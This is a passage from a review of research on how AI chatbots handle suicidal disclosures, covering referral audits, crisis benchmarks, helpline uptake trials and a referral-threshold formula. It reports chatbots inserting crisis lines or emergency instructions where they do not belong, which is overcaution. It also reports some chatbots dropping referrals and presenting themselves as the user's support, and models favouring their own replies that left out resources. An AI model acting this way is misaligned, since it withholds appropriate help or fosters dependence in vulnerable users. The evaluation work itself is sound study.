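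Results from a year earlier, in 2025, were less uniform. Ryan McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, after clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels of risk. ChatGPT and Claude directly answered every very-low-risk question and none of the very-high-risk ones. At the levels in between, how often the chatbots answered directly did not reliably follow the clinicians' ratings. The study measured when a chatbot declines to answer a question, which may have a different threshold from making a referral.

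### The first referral

In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots with 15 opening messages at three levels of severity. Five messages expressed a wish to be dead, five expressed thoughts of killing oneself, and five expressed intent to act, in most cases that same day. Each chatbot received each message ten times. The chatbots gave referrals in 99.7% of first replies, so severity could make almost no difference to whether they gave one at this stage. Nearly all of the first referrals named a specific resource such as a crisis line.

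We can work backwards from the escalation threshold formula to see what this behaviour implies. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 2% of the people who write "I wish I could go to sleep and never wake up" are in danger. A chatbot that always refers them is acting as if a referral does at least 49 times as much good to someone in danger as it does harm to someone who is not. If the chatbot overestimates the danger at 20%, the ratio need only be 4 to 1. The audit can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because it recorded the chatbots' responses but not the probabilities they assigned.

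The audit also gives only an upper limit for the threshold. No opening message was milder than a wish to be dead, so we don't know whether the chatbots would also refer users to crisis services if they said they were exhausted, grieving or sick of their job. Regulation may explain part of the uniformity in the chatbots' responses, because California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts as of January 2026.

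### When the user says no

The simulated user turned down the first referral with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." If the next reply still contained a referral, the user refused again in slightly different words, up to ten times. Nepal and colleagues define a chatbot's persistence as the number of refusals after which it still gave a referral. The user then asked to talk about something else and sent ten lines about medieval history, regardless of the chatbot's replies.

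Claude Opus 5.5 was the least persistent, repeating its referral through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most persistent, at 9.94. Eight of the chatbots dropped the referral at the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Across all conversations, 27% still contained a referral after the tenth refusal. Price and size did not predict which chatbots persisted. The table shows seven of the chatbots.

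| Chatbot | Conversations still containing a referral after ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 2% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91% | 11% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 99% | 55% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 98% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 84% | 1% |
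| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 76% |

The chatbots all received the same script, so they had the same evidence about the user. Differences in their replies must come from how they interpret a refusal or how they weigh the benefit and harm of repeating a referral. A user who has just declined a helpline is less likely to call it, so repeating the referral has a smaller benefit, and it may annoy the user more. Both effects raise the threshold for repeating it. But people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, so a refusal may itself be a weak sign of danger.

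A chatbot that applied this reasoning would soon stop suggesting a crisis line to a user who had mentioned only a wish to be dead, but would keep suggesting one to a user who intended to act today. The chatbots adjusted only slightly to severity, persisting through an average of 3.0 refusals after a wish to be dead, 3.3 after active suicidal thoughts and 4.3 after a statement of intent. The gap between the most and least severe messages was about 1.3 refusals, compared with almost ten between the most and least persistent chatbots.

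The severity of the opening disclosure made more difference after the user changed the subject. Chatbots returned to the referral in 40% of conversations that had opened with a wish to be dead, 53% of those with active suicidal thoughts and 68% of those with suicidal intent. Within the same chatbot, the odds of a renewed referral were ten times as high after intent as after a wish to be dead. With all chatbots pooled, the odds were only three times as high, because some chatbots returned to the referral almost always or almost never.

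Persistence in referring users to outside help is, on its own, a poor measure of caution. Gemini 3.7 Flash always kept up the referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral immediately, asked about safety in the same reply, and returned to outside help later in three quarters of its conversations. On the scale of response levels, it moved down from referring to asking. That may be sensible, since the user's answer could show whether to insist. But Nepal and colleagues note that nobody has tested which kind of persistence leads people to seek help, and they consider dropping the subject after a single refusal hard to justify.

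Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to get outside help after a refusal, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping them, though that question might have helped most. Someone may fear the cost, being overheard on the phone, or a repeat of what happened the last time they told anybody. The first fear calls for referral to a free service, the second to a text line, and the third to a friend instead of a clinician. Asking about the obstacle is therefore useful in the decision-theoretic sense, because the answer would change what the chatbot should do next. Crisis-response programmes for teachers and other laypeople teach them to persuade the person in crisis to accept help, and understanding the obstacles is central to that.

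Chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. The correlation across the 17 chatbots was strong (−0.80), but the measure of how often they presented themselves this way is the least reliable in the study. One language model coded all the replies. On a sample of 200, it flagged this behaviour in 35%, whereas a second model, from Anthropic, flagged it in 14.5% of the replies it could code.

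In all five product lines with two versions to compare, the newer version persisted less. The two OpenAI lines account for most of the change. Their mean persistence fell by about half between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Both Claude lines were already near zero. Gemini Flash fell from 9.94 to 9.33, but excluding conversations that ended on an empty reply removes more than half of that drop. OpenAI may have decided that its older models nagged, or the change may be a side effect of training for something else. Either way, the second threshold moved a long way within a few months, while the first stayed the same.

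Few real users would refuse ten times in nearly the same words, as in the script, and many would explain themselves, relent or leave. The differences between chatbots after one or two refusals therefore matter more in practice than the differences after ten.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

A reply can include the wrong referral. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested the content of replies in more detail. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and finalised a list of criteria for each, such as naming a suitable crisis service or a particular safety step. The lists averaged about ten criteria. A language model drafted most of the lists, and the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria. Three language models then judged whether the final replies of 25 chatbot models met the criteria.

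The best model met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. By median score, models did well on criteria for what to avoid and worse on criteria for what to do.

| Type of criterion | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
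| Practical resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Stating the limits of an AI | 8.3% | 84.6% |

In 35.3% of conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one of the resource actions that the clinicians had specified. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

In most of these failures the chatbot offered incomplete help rather than none, so the result does not contradict the near-universal referrals in the other audit. Rein and colleagues examined a random 200 of the failures and found that the chatbot offered some route to another person in 94.5% and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. In the remaining 5.5%, it offered nothing at any point in the conversation. If the sample is representative of the full 35.3%, the models offered no help in about 2% of the crises they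 recognised. Some of the other failures occurred because the scoring rule counts only the final reply. In 21% of the multi-turn cases, the chatbot had given a route to help earlier and did not repeat it.

Longer answers also tend to score higher, even though a person in acute distress may not read a long reply. The top-ranked model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words per reply, compared with 320 for the typical model. A simple adjustment for length moves it from first place to seventh.

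In a follow-up test, the researchers showed each model its own reply that had failed a criterion next to one that met it, and asked which was the better message to send. The models mostly chose their own reply, although they could identify the one that met the criterion when told what it was. Weighted by importance, this pattern accounted for 85% of the failures. When the missing element was resources, the models explicitly justified the omission in their explanations in 39% of cases. So a good part of the gap may come from models and clinicians disagreeing about how much crisis response a message calls for, more than from models failing to notice the crisis. But the models also tended to prefer their own replies for other reasons. They chose the alternative 10% of the time when it came from a clinician and 34% when it came from another model.

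One model in the audit had a poorly targeted filter that returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, including 34.2% of those in which the user was becoming more agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. An audit that counted refusals as safe would have scored all these empty replies as safe.

Chatbots' other weak point is asking questions. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 combinations of model, instructions and reasoning setting in 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or none of these. Scores for clinical judgement averaged 99.8 out of 100. Scores for exploring the risk (finding out how immediate it is, what makes it worse and what protects the person) averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. The best current models explore risk well, but weaker ones sound supportive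 without collecting the facts needed to tell ordinary distress from an emergency.

More reasoning improved the risk scores in 9 matched comparisons and lowered them in 21, with a small average loss. In the hotel-booking experiment described earlier, reasoning helped models apply a cost ratio the researchers gave them. K-Bench includes no such ratio, so models that reason for longer have nothing more precise to apply. Instructing models to act as a warm source of emotional support made little difference on average, though it helped a few weak models a great deal.

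### How far clinicians agree

All of these scores depend on someone's view of the right reply. The most careful check of that view is a study of VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They rated whether the chatbot detected the risk, confirmed it by asking, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI. The clinicians and most of the researchers work for Spring Health, which developed the test.

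Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A language model using the same rating form reached 0.81 when compared with the clinicians' majority view. The higher score does not show that the model is a better judge than a clinician, because a majority vote reduces the effect of individual quirks. Language model judges also failed to flag 15–23% of the ratings that the clinicians considered highly harmful, depending on the model.

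When two clinicians disagreed, most often one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. They disagreed most about guiding the user to human care, the decision a referral threshold governs, with different ratings on 34% of comparisons.

Other projects have found similarly limited agreement between clinicians, including the 71–77% among OpenAI's. In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians chose the same level of suicide risk (none, low, high or imminent) in only 65.7% of comparisons. Across the four kinds of risk, most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, especially high and imminent. Clinicians agree much more on whether a risk exists than on how urgent it is. An audit can therefore judge with some confidence whether a chatbot should have responded at all, but with less confidence whether it should have gone from giving a helpline number to telling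 the user to call an ambulance.

The VERA-MH ratings also suggest that chatbots have improved at the first referral. Bentley and colleagues' language-model judge marked down 12% of the 90 conversations because the chatbot gave no valid round-the-clock crisis service, and half of the 90 because it failed to confirm whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. The chatbots in that study are older than the ones Nepal and colleagues tested, and its simulated users often disclosed less openly, so the comparison is loose. In the newer audit, too, chatbots failed to ask about risk much more often than they failed to give a referral.

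### Crisis responses in the wrong place

The clearest evidence of overreaction comes from simulated therapy sessions. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 250 moments from simulated sessions of prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress. The patient retells a frightening memory in detail, with a therapist's support, and learns that the distress is bearable. The therapist is supposed to keep the patient focused on the memory, but three of the models often interrupted with breathing exercises or told the patient they were safe.

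Judges flagged 274 cases in which a model inserted crisis lines or emergency services where they did not belong. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounted for 139 of these and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for two. In 49 cases, Gemini mistook a patient's memory for a present emergency and gave instructions for surviving it. It told one patient who was recalling a hostage situation to follow the orders of the authorities on the scene.

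In these false alarms, the words describe danger but the context shows that it has passed, so a model that reacts to the words alone will get every such case wrong. The difference between 139 cases and two shows that a model can avoid most of these errors.

The paper's evidence does not fully support its title. No patient took part, so the researchers did not observe any clinical harm. They attribute the behaviour to safety training but did not compare models with and without it. The judges were all language models, and in 70.8% of cases they disagreed about whether a scenario warranted a crisis response. Unlike a therapist who leads this exercise, a general-purpose assistant has not assessed the person beforehand and has no follow-up session with them, so more caution may be right when someone relives a trauma alone with a chatbot at night.

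A second experiment in the same paper shows how much a model's apparent performance depends on the measure used. The models had to help a client challenge an unhelpful thought, such as one about housework or sleep. They almost never added safety messages to the 146 ordinary exercises. The researchers then gave 29 exercises an extra sentence in which the client mentioned thoughts of hurting themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added safety content in 31% of these cases, usually a brief check-in after completing the exercise, and the other three models added none.

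Suhas and colleagues count the check-ins as interference because they instructed the models to leave out crisis resources unless the danger was imminent. Under the VERA-MH rules, a chatbot that fails to ask about safety after such a sentence has "high potential for harm". The same reply would therefore fail one audit and pass the other. The first set of rules was written to protect a therapy exercise and the second to catch emergencies, so a developer has to choose between them before interpreting either score.

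### Developers' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish results from their own tests. In late 2025, Anthropic reported how often its models responded appropriately to simulated users when they were tested without the standing instructions Claude receives in Anthropic's app.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
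| Conversations of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation that had gone wrong | 36% | 73% | 91% |
| Refusing harmless requests (lower is better) | 0% | 0.075% | 0.075% |

The three models perform almost the same on single messages, but tests with longer conversations show a large improvement. For the third test, the company had each new model continue real conversations from the middle. Users had shared these conversations as feedback, and older models had handled some of them badly.

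The last row measures only one kind of overreaction, refusal, which occurred in fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests. If a student asks about research on suicide prevention and Claude answers in full but adds a helpline number the student doesn't need, the response still counts as a success. A model could refer every novelist and researcher to a crisis line and still score 0%. The figure is therefore informative about the threshold for refusing part of a request, but not about the threshold for a referral.

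Those models are now about a year old, and progress since then has not been steady. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the document that describes a model's tests at release, reports "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company says it largely fixed them by changing the standing instructions in its app. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. Its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes mixed results. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. (The last two findings cover all sensitive topics together, not suicide alone.)

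A fix made through standing instructions reaches people who use Anthropic's app, but not people who use the same model through another company's product, unless that company writes similar instructions. Audits of the bare models, such as Nepal and colleagues', can't detect such a fix. The app version of Claude may well persist longer, or less, than the 0.01 refusals they measured.

OpenAI scored its October 2025 version of GPT-5 at 91% on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. It chose these conversations because models tended to fail them, so the error rate in ordinary use should be lower. Clinicians who compared answers for the company found 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Anthropic and OpenAI each decide what counts as a good answer in their own tests, so Anthropic's 86% and OpenAI's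 91% can't be ranked against each other. Each company's scores can still show whether its models are improving by its own standard.

### The missing tests of false alarms

To find a threshold, an audit needs cases on both sides of it. Most of them test only one side.

| Audit | Conversations without signs of risk | How an unneeded crisis response affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Nepal and colleagues | None | Not measured |
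| DistressBench | None | Not reported |
| VERA-MH | About one in seven, by clinicians' ratings | Rated "suboptimal", with low potential for harm |
| K-Bench | 40 of 200 | Cannot lower the combined risk score |
| Anthropic's single messages | A separate set of harmless requests | Counts only if the model refuses |
| Suhas and colleagues | Mostly patients recalling past events | Counts as a failure |

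VERA-MH defines missing a sign of risk as having "high potential for harm", but seeing risk where there is none as merely suboptimal. This is defensible for a single conversation, and it matches Anthropic's and OpenAI's stated preference for false alarms over missed risk, but it leaves out any effect a false alarm may have on what the user discloses next time.

K-Bench does not score clinical judgement or risk exploration in conversations that contain no risk. A model that urged all 40 users in these conversations to call a helpline would lose nothing on the combined risk score, and could lose points only on general qualities such as respect for the user's autonomy. Developers who train a model to do well on these tests therefore have strong reason to lower its referral threshold and little reason to raise it.

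The missing audit would not be hard to run. Researchers could add lower-risk messages to the 15 openings, from people who are worn out, grieving, furious with an employer or writing a crime novel, and record how often each message draws a referral. A chatbot's implicit threshold is the point at which it refers half the time, as in the hotel-booking experiment. Suppose that point falls between a message whose senders are in danger 0.1% of the time and one whose senders are in danger 0.5% of the time. The chatbot is then acting as if a referral does between 199 and 999 times as much good in an emergency as harm outside one, and clinicians and users could debate whether that is right. To show that a chatbot refers fewer than 1% of the people who write a harmless message, researchers would need about 300 conversations without a single referral. Testing 17 chatbots would take about 5,100 conversations,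 twice as many as Nepal and colleagues ran. Estimating the percentages would be harder, because nobody knows how many of the people who write a given sentence are in danger.

Some effects show up only in audits that cover more than suicide risk. SIM-VAIL, which Weilnhammer and another group of colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, scores chatbots on 13 kinds of mental health risk. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* reports that the researchers ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and mania. Chatbots did worst with psychosis and mania. The researchers also noticed that a change that made a chatbot less likely to enable harm could also encourage emotional dependence, a trade-off the blogger epachesky highlights in *How do we understand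 when AI chatbots fail*. The chatbots that dropped the referral and offered themselves as support may be an example, and an audit that scored only harmful content would have rated them as safe.

Audits can't measure how a reply affects the person who reads it, because their users are simulated. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that K-Bench measures whether a conversation fits a clinical rubric, not whether anyone seeks help or feels better. A referral gets the same score whether the user would have called the number or closed the app. Simulated users also can't be put off by repeated referrals. Nepal and colleagues' simulated user was told about outside help up to eleven times, changed the subject, and kept chatting about medieval food. A real user might have left after the second reply and never mentioned their distress again, without any change to the chatbot's score.

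## Trials and field studies of crisis referral

A helpline number protects a user in danger only if they contact the service and the contact leaves them safer. The benefit of a referral, B in the threshold formula, is therefore the share of people who make contact because they saw the number, multiplied by how much good the contact does. Most people who see a number do not use it straight away. Many of those who do use it feel better by the end of the conversation, but it is much less certain that they are less likely to attempt suicide afterwards.

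### How many people use the number

The lowest figures come from search advertising. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) describes a campaign that advertised the US suicide hotline to people who searched for suicide-related terms. Over 16 days in 2019, Google showed the ad 16,505 times. People clicked on it 664 times (4.0%) and then made 101 calls, or one call for every 163 times the ad appeared. The share of people who called is probably higher, because one person may search many times in an evening. But the campaign had no control group, and some callers might have found the number anyway, since Google often shows its own hotline banner above the results of such searches.

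The paper's title calls it a randomised trial, but the researchers randomised only the web page people reached after clicking, and only in a second campaign in Australia. Pages tailored to the visitor's age did no better than a general page, and did worse among people who had searched for milder phrases such as "feeling so alone".

Koko, a peer-support app, scans posts for signs of a mental health crisis and replies with a list of crisis services. For *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (2019), Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock asked flagged users, typically about 11 hours later, whether they had tried any of the services. Among users who had seen only the list, 39.8% of those who replied said yes. But fewer than half replied, and if none of the others had used a service, the share would be 16.1%.

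| Setting | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google ad for the US hotline | Calling after seeing the ad | 0.6% of showings |
| Self-test on the Dutch helpline's website | Opening the page about contacting the helpline | Under 10% of test-takers |
| Koko, list of services only | Saying later that they tried a service | 16% of everyone flagged, 40% of those who replied |

Of the three, Koko is the most like an AI assistant, because its users receive the referral as a reply just after writing about their distress in a chat window. But Koko's users came to the app for emotional support, and someone who mentions despair while asking for help with a cover letter may be less willing to contact a service.

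The formula needs the effect of showing a hotline number compared with not showing one, and none of these figures quite measures that. Everyone flagged in the Koko trial saw the list. Onie and colleagues cite a news report that banners on search pages raised calls to the US hotline by 10% in some instances, but this figure doesn't measure what share of the people who saw a banner called because of it.

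### Whether a better message helps

The Koko researchers also tested whether they could persuade more people to use the list. A bot asked users in the intervention group how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8% said "very likely". The others saw a menu of common obstacles and could tap one to read a short reply. Over half (53.1%) said they just wanted to chat, 42.5% did not want anyone to call the police, and 30.7% felt their thoughts were too intense to share.

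In the intervention group, 48.9% of those who replied to the follow-up had used a service, compared with 39.8% of those who saw only the list. If everyone who did not reply is counted as not having used one, the shares were 20.5% and 16.1%. This means one more person used a service for every 11 to 23 people in the intervention group. Users reported the outcome themselves, and Morris co-founded Koko. Only the intervention group was asked how likely they were to use the services, so the question may have caused some of the increase.

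A similar intervention did not increase immediate contact in the Netherlands. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited 1,222 people whose self-test showed severe suicidal thoughts and who did not expect to contact the helpline. Nearly all of them named their main obstacle, most often that their problems were not serious enough. Half then received standard advice, and half received a message about the obstacle they had named, with quotes from counsellors and a person who had sought help. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those who got the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who got standard advice. Given the size of the trial, the message's true effect could be anywhere from a decrease of about ten percentage points to an increase of about four.

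The tailored message did make people say they were slightly more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.55). This fits a review by Gulliver and colleagues, which found that programmes promoting help-seeking improve attitudes towards it but on average do not change behaviour. Nepal and colleagues describe the same pattern. Developers who test crisis messages should therefore measure contacts, because a message can increase users' intention to seek help without leading any of them to do so.

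The helpline button at the end of the Dutch trial may have mattered more than the message. The last screen offered two choices, "exit" and "helpline". If dropouts are counted as not clicking, about 22% of the 1,222 participants chose "helpline", although the researchers had excluded the people most likely to make contact. Normally, fewer than 10% of test-takers reach the contact page. The comparison is not randomised, and people who volunteer for a study may be more willing to follow its suggestions, but a direct choice like this would be easy to test in an assistant.

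Trials like these are rare. Many platforms automatically show hotlines when young people search for or post about suicide, but *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) notes that little research has examined whether young people use them. The paper reports a randomised test of a single-session intervention (a short programme completed in one sitting) embedded in social media. Harvard University's *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 3)*, another trial of a message about obstacles, stopped early because it could not recruit enough people.

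### Help negation

People with suicidal thoughts often refuse or avoid help, and those with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek it. Psychologists call this help negation. One explanation is that suicidal thoughts and the distress that comes with them interfere with problem-solving, so avoiding a conversation seems better than having one. If help negation is strong among an assistant's users, the people with the most to gain from a referral will be the least likely to follow it, and the share of users who use the crisis number will overstate the referral's benefit.

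The online studies give only partial support for this. In the Australian campaign, people clicked on the ad after 3.5% of high-risk searches, such as "I want to die", and after 5.1% of milder ones. *Using Google Search Ads to Promote Lethal Means Safety in Military Veterans* also found the poorest engagement among searches about suicidal thoughts. But the Australians who clicked after a high-risk search were more likely to use what the website offered, so about 1.1% of showings led to some engagement for both kinds of search. The ads never used the word "suicide", which may have made them seem less relevant to people who had searched for it.

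On Koko, people with suicidal thoughts were no less likely than others to say they would use the services. In the Dutch trial, the severity of suicidal thoughts did not predict who clicked through. But the participants had all posted on a support app or taken a self-test on a helpline's website, and people who most avoid help may do neither. Some of them may still mention their suicidal thoughts to a general-purpose assistant, so help negation could be stronger among its users than these trials suggest.

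People who refuse a crisis referral sometimes use a crisis service later. Some Koko users said that the software had made a mistake and they were not in crisis. Of those who replied to the follow-up, 40.7% said they had used a crisis service after all.

### What happens during the contact

Most studies of helplines compare callers at the beginning and end of a call. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies and rated 80% of them at high risk of bias. Only two were randomised trials. In one of the 33 studies, raters listened to 100 calls to an Australian helpline for children and young people and found that suicidal thoughts usually eased, although 14% of callers were still suicidal at the end. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes similar results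 for text services. In a survey of people who used the US lifeline's chat, 45% of those with suicidal thoughts said they felt less suicidal afterwards, and two thirds found the chat helpful.

These studies have no control group, so they can't show how much of the improvement the helpline caused. People tend to call when they feel at their worst, and many would feel somewhat better an hour later even if nobody answered. People who hang up in frustration are also less likely to fill in a survey.

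The strongest evidence that the conversation itself matters comes from a trial by Madelyn Gould and colleagues, which randomised when US crisis centres trained their counsellors in suicide intervention. Monitors who didn't know the callers listened to 1,507 calls. The odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end were 1.74 times as high with a trained counsellor. The trial compares trained counsellors with those not yet trained, so it doesn't measure the benefit of calling over not calling, but the result is hard to explain unless what counsellors say makes a difference.

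Helpline quality varies considerably. In a study of 1,431 US calls from 2003 and 2004, counsellors failed to ask half of the callers about suicidal thoughts, and 15.6% of calls fell below the minimum acceptable standard. Peer forums seem to be a riskier referral than trained counsellors. In a survey of 106 users of a moderated Dutch forum, 35% felt better after visiting it, 53% felt no change and 12% felt worse.

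### After the contact ends

Feeling better at the end of a call is a useful outcome, but it may not last. Counsellors often refer callers to further care, but in one of Gould's studies only 44% of callers given such a referral had used mental health care by the follow-up. In the Chinese study *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, 16.8% of the young people whom researchers could follow up had harmed themselves with suicidal intent or attempted suicide within a year of the call. This figure shows that a call is rarely enough by itself, but not that the hotline failed, because the callers were already at high risk and the study had no comparison group.

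Follow-up calls from the helpline may help. Gould and colleagues interviewed 550 people who had received them, and 79.6% said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. But people cannot know what they would have done without the calls, and those who felt helped were probably more willing to be interviewed.

Evidence about deaths comes from the US lifeline's switch to the three-digit number 988 in July 2022. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) reports that people have contacted 988 more than 23 million times. Vishal Patel and colleagues used earlier trends to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide through 2024 without the new number. They projected 39,901 deaths, but the actual number was 35,529, or 11% lower, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide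 Deaths* (2026). The reduction was 18.2% in the ten states where use of the lifeline grew most and 10.6% in the ten where it grew least.

The difference between the states is consistent with a benefit from 988, but the policy researcher Michiko Ueda-Ballmer points out in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that the states that promoted it most may also have invested more in other kinds of prevention. The sizeable reduction in states with little growth suggests that something else was also lowering deaths, or that the projection was too high. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* adds that suicide deaths at all ages fell only modestly in 2024 and were roughly stable in provisional data for 2025. The study is a good reason to think that an easily remembered helpline can save lives, but developers can't use it to estimate how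 many lives they would save by showing a helpline number in a chat window.

### How low uptake moves the threshold

Let u be the share of people in danger who make contact because of the referral and would not have done so otherwise. If only contact helps, the threshold formula becomes

threshold = C ÷ (u × B + C),

where B is now the benefit of making contact. The table uses the invented values from earlier, in which contact does 99 times as much good in an emergency as an unneeded referral does harm. It also assumes that nobody would have made contact without the referral, so these thresholds are lower than the real ones would be.

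| Share who make contact (u) | Taken from | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Everyone follows the referral | 1.0% |
| 20.5% | Koko, list and replies to obstacles | 4.7% |
| 16.1% | Koko, list only | 5.9% |
| 0.6% | Google ad | 62% |

If half of the 16.1% would have found a service anyway, the threshold would rise from 5.9% to about 11%.

Low uptake also strengthens the case for asking before referring. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, referring everyone produced a net benefit of 1,000 units, compared with 1,386 for asking first. If 16.1% of the people in danger follow the referral, referring everyone produces a net loss of 661 units, while asking first still produces a net benefit of 57 units.

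These results depend on how much an unneeded referral bothers people. If a chatbot refers everyone in a group of whom 2% are in danger, a needed referral must do 49 times as much good as an unneeded one does harm. At 16.1% uptake, contact with the crisis service must do about 300 times as much good as an unneeded referral does harm. That is plausible if the referral is one sentence at the end of a caring reply, but much less so if it replaces the reply. The formula also leaves out people who save the number and call a month later, whom none of these studies could count.

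### What an assistant could offer besides a number

The easiest improvement is to match the referral to how the user is communicating. Among Koko users who saw only the list and replied to the follow-up, 14.4% had used a crisis text line and 4.6% had used a suicide hotline. For someone who is typing to an assistant and says they just want to chat, a text or web chat service is a better first suggestion than a phone number. An assistant could also ask what is stopping the user from contacting a service and respond to the answer. The Koko bot did roughly this, but the chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' audit almost never did.

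Safety plans have better evidence than a helpline number alone. Ghosh, Tack and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* that studies of patients have linked safety plans to less suicidal behaviour and more engagement with treatment, though there is little evidence about deaths. In clinics, safety plans combined with follow-up calls are also cheap enough to justify a threshold below 1%. An assistant could help a user write a plan in the same conversation, and the plan would be useful even to someone who never calls a helpline.

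No one has shown that a safety plan written with an assistant works as well as one written with a clinician. Ghosh and colleagues held online focus groups with 30 young adults to help design an automated text-message version, and excluded anyone who might be in imminent danger. Several participants said they avoided telling friends or family because they feared being a burden or because people had dismissed them before. An assistant that fills in "call your mother" without asking may therefore produce a plan that the user will not follow.

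Spahn and colleagues review randomised trials of short self-help material. A six-part online programme produced a small reduction in suicidal thoughts compared with a waiting list. Reading an article by someone who had lived through a suicidal crisis slightly lowered readers' suicide risk, and the effect was still present a week later. A website for men with depression and suicidal thoughts did no better than screening and information about services. An assistant could offer such material to people with passive or long-standing suicidal thoughts, but the effects are too small for it to replace help from a person when someone is in immediate danger.

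Follow-up contact is the hardest part for an assistant to copy. In the ED-SAFE study, where attempts fell by about a fifth, psychologists made most of the calls. *Suicide Prevention and Follow-Up Services* describes more mixed results from simpler contact. A French trial of phone calls one and three months after discharge found no significant difference in later attempts, and only one of two postcard trials found a benefit. With the user's permission, an assistant could send a message the next day to ask how they are and whether they reached anyone. This would cost almost nothing, but some users would find it intrusive, and nobody knows whether a message from software has any of the effect of a call from a person.

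Companies could run a trial that compares giving users a crisis line number alone with giving them the number and asking about obstacles. It would need about 1,200 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Koko's, and every participant would still receive a referral. Roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, far more than the trial would need.

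## Why people hide suicidal thoughts from those who could help

Surveys suggest that about half of people with suicidal thoughts keep them to themselves, and many of them fear what a listener would do. As the break-even calculation showed, a more sensitive system can catch fewer emergencies if it discourages enough people from disclosing. But the fear is mostly about hospitals, police and parents, so it is a strong argument against alerting other people too readily and a much weaker one against showing a helpline number.

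### How many people stay silent

*Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* cites a meta-analysis by Hallford and colleagues, who estimated that fewer than half of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had disclosed them. In *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, Mérelle and colleagues (2018) found that 48% of adults with suicidal thoughts did not tell others.

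People who see a therapist may still hide their suicidal thoughts from them. McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (*Non-disclosing youth*, 2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year. Of those who answered the question, 39% had never told the professional about the thoughts. About one in six had told nobody.

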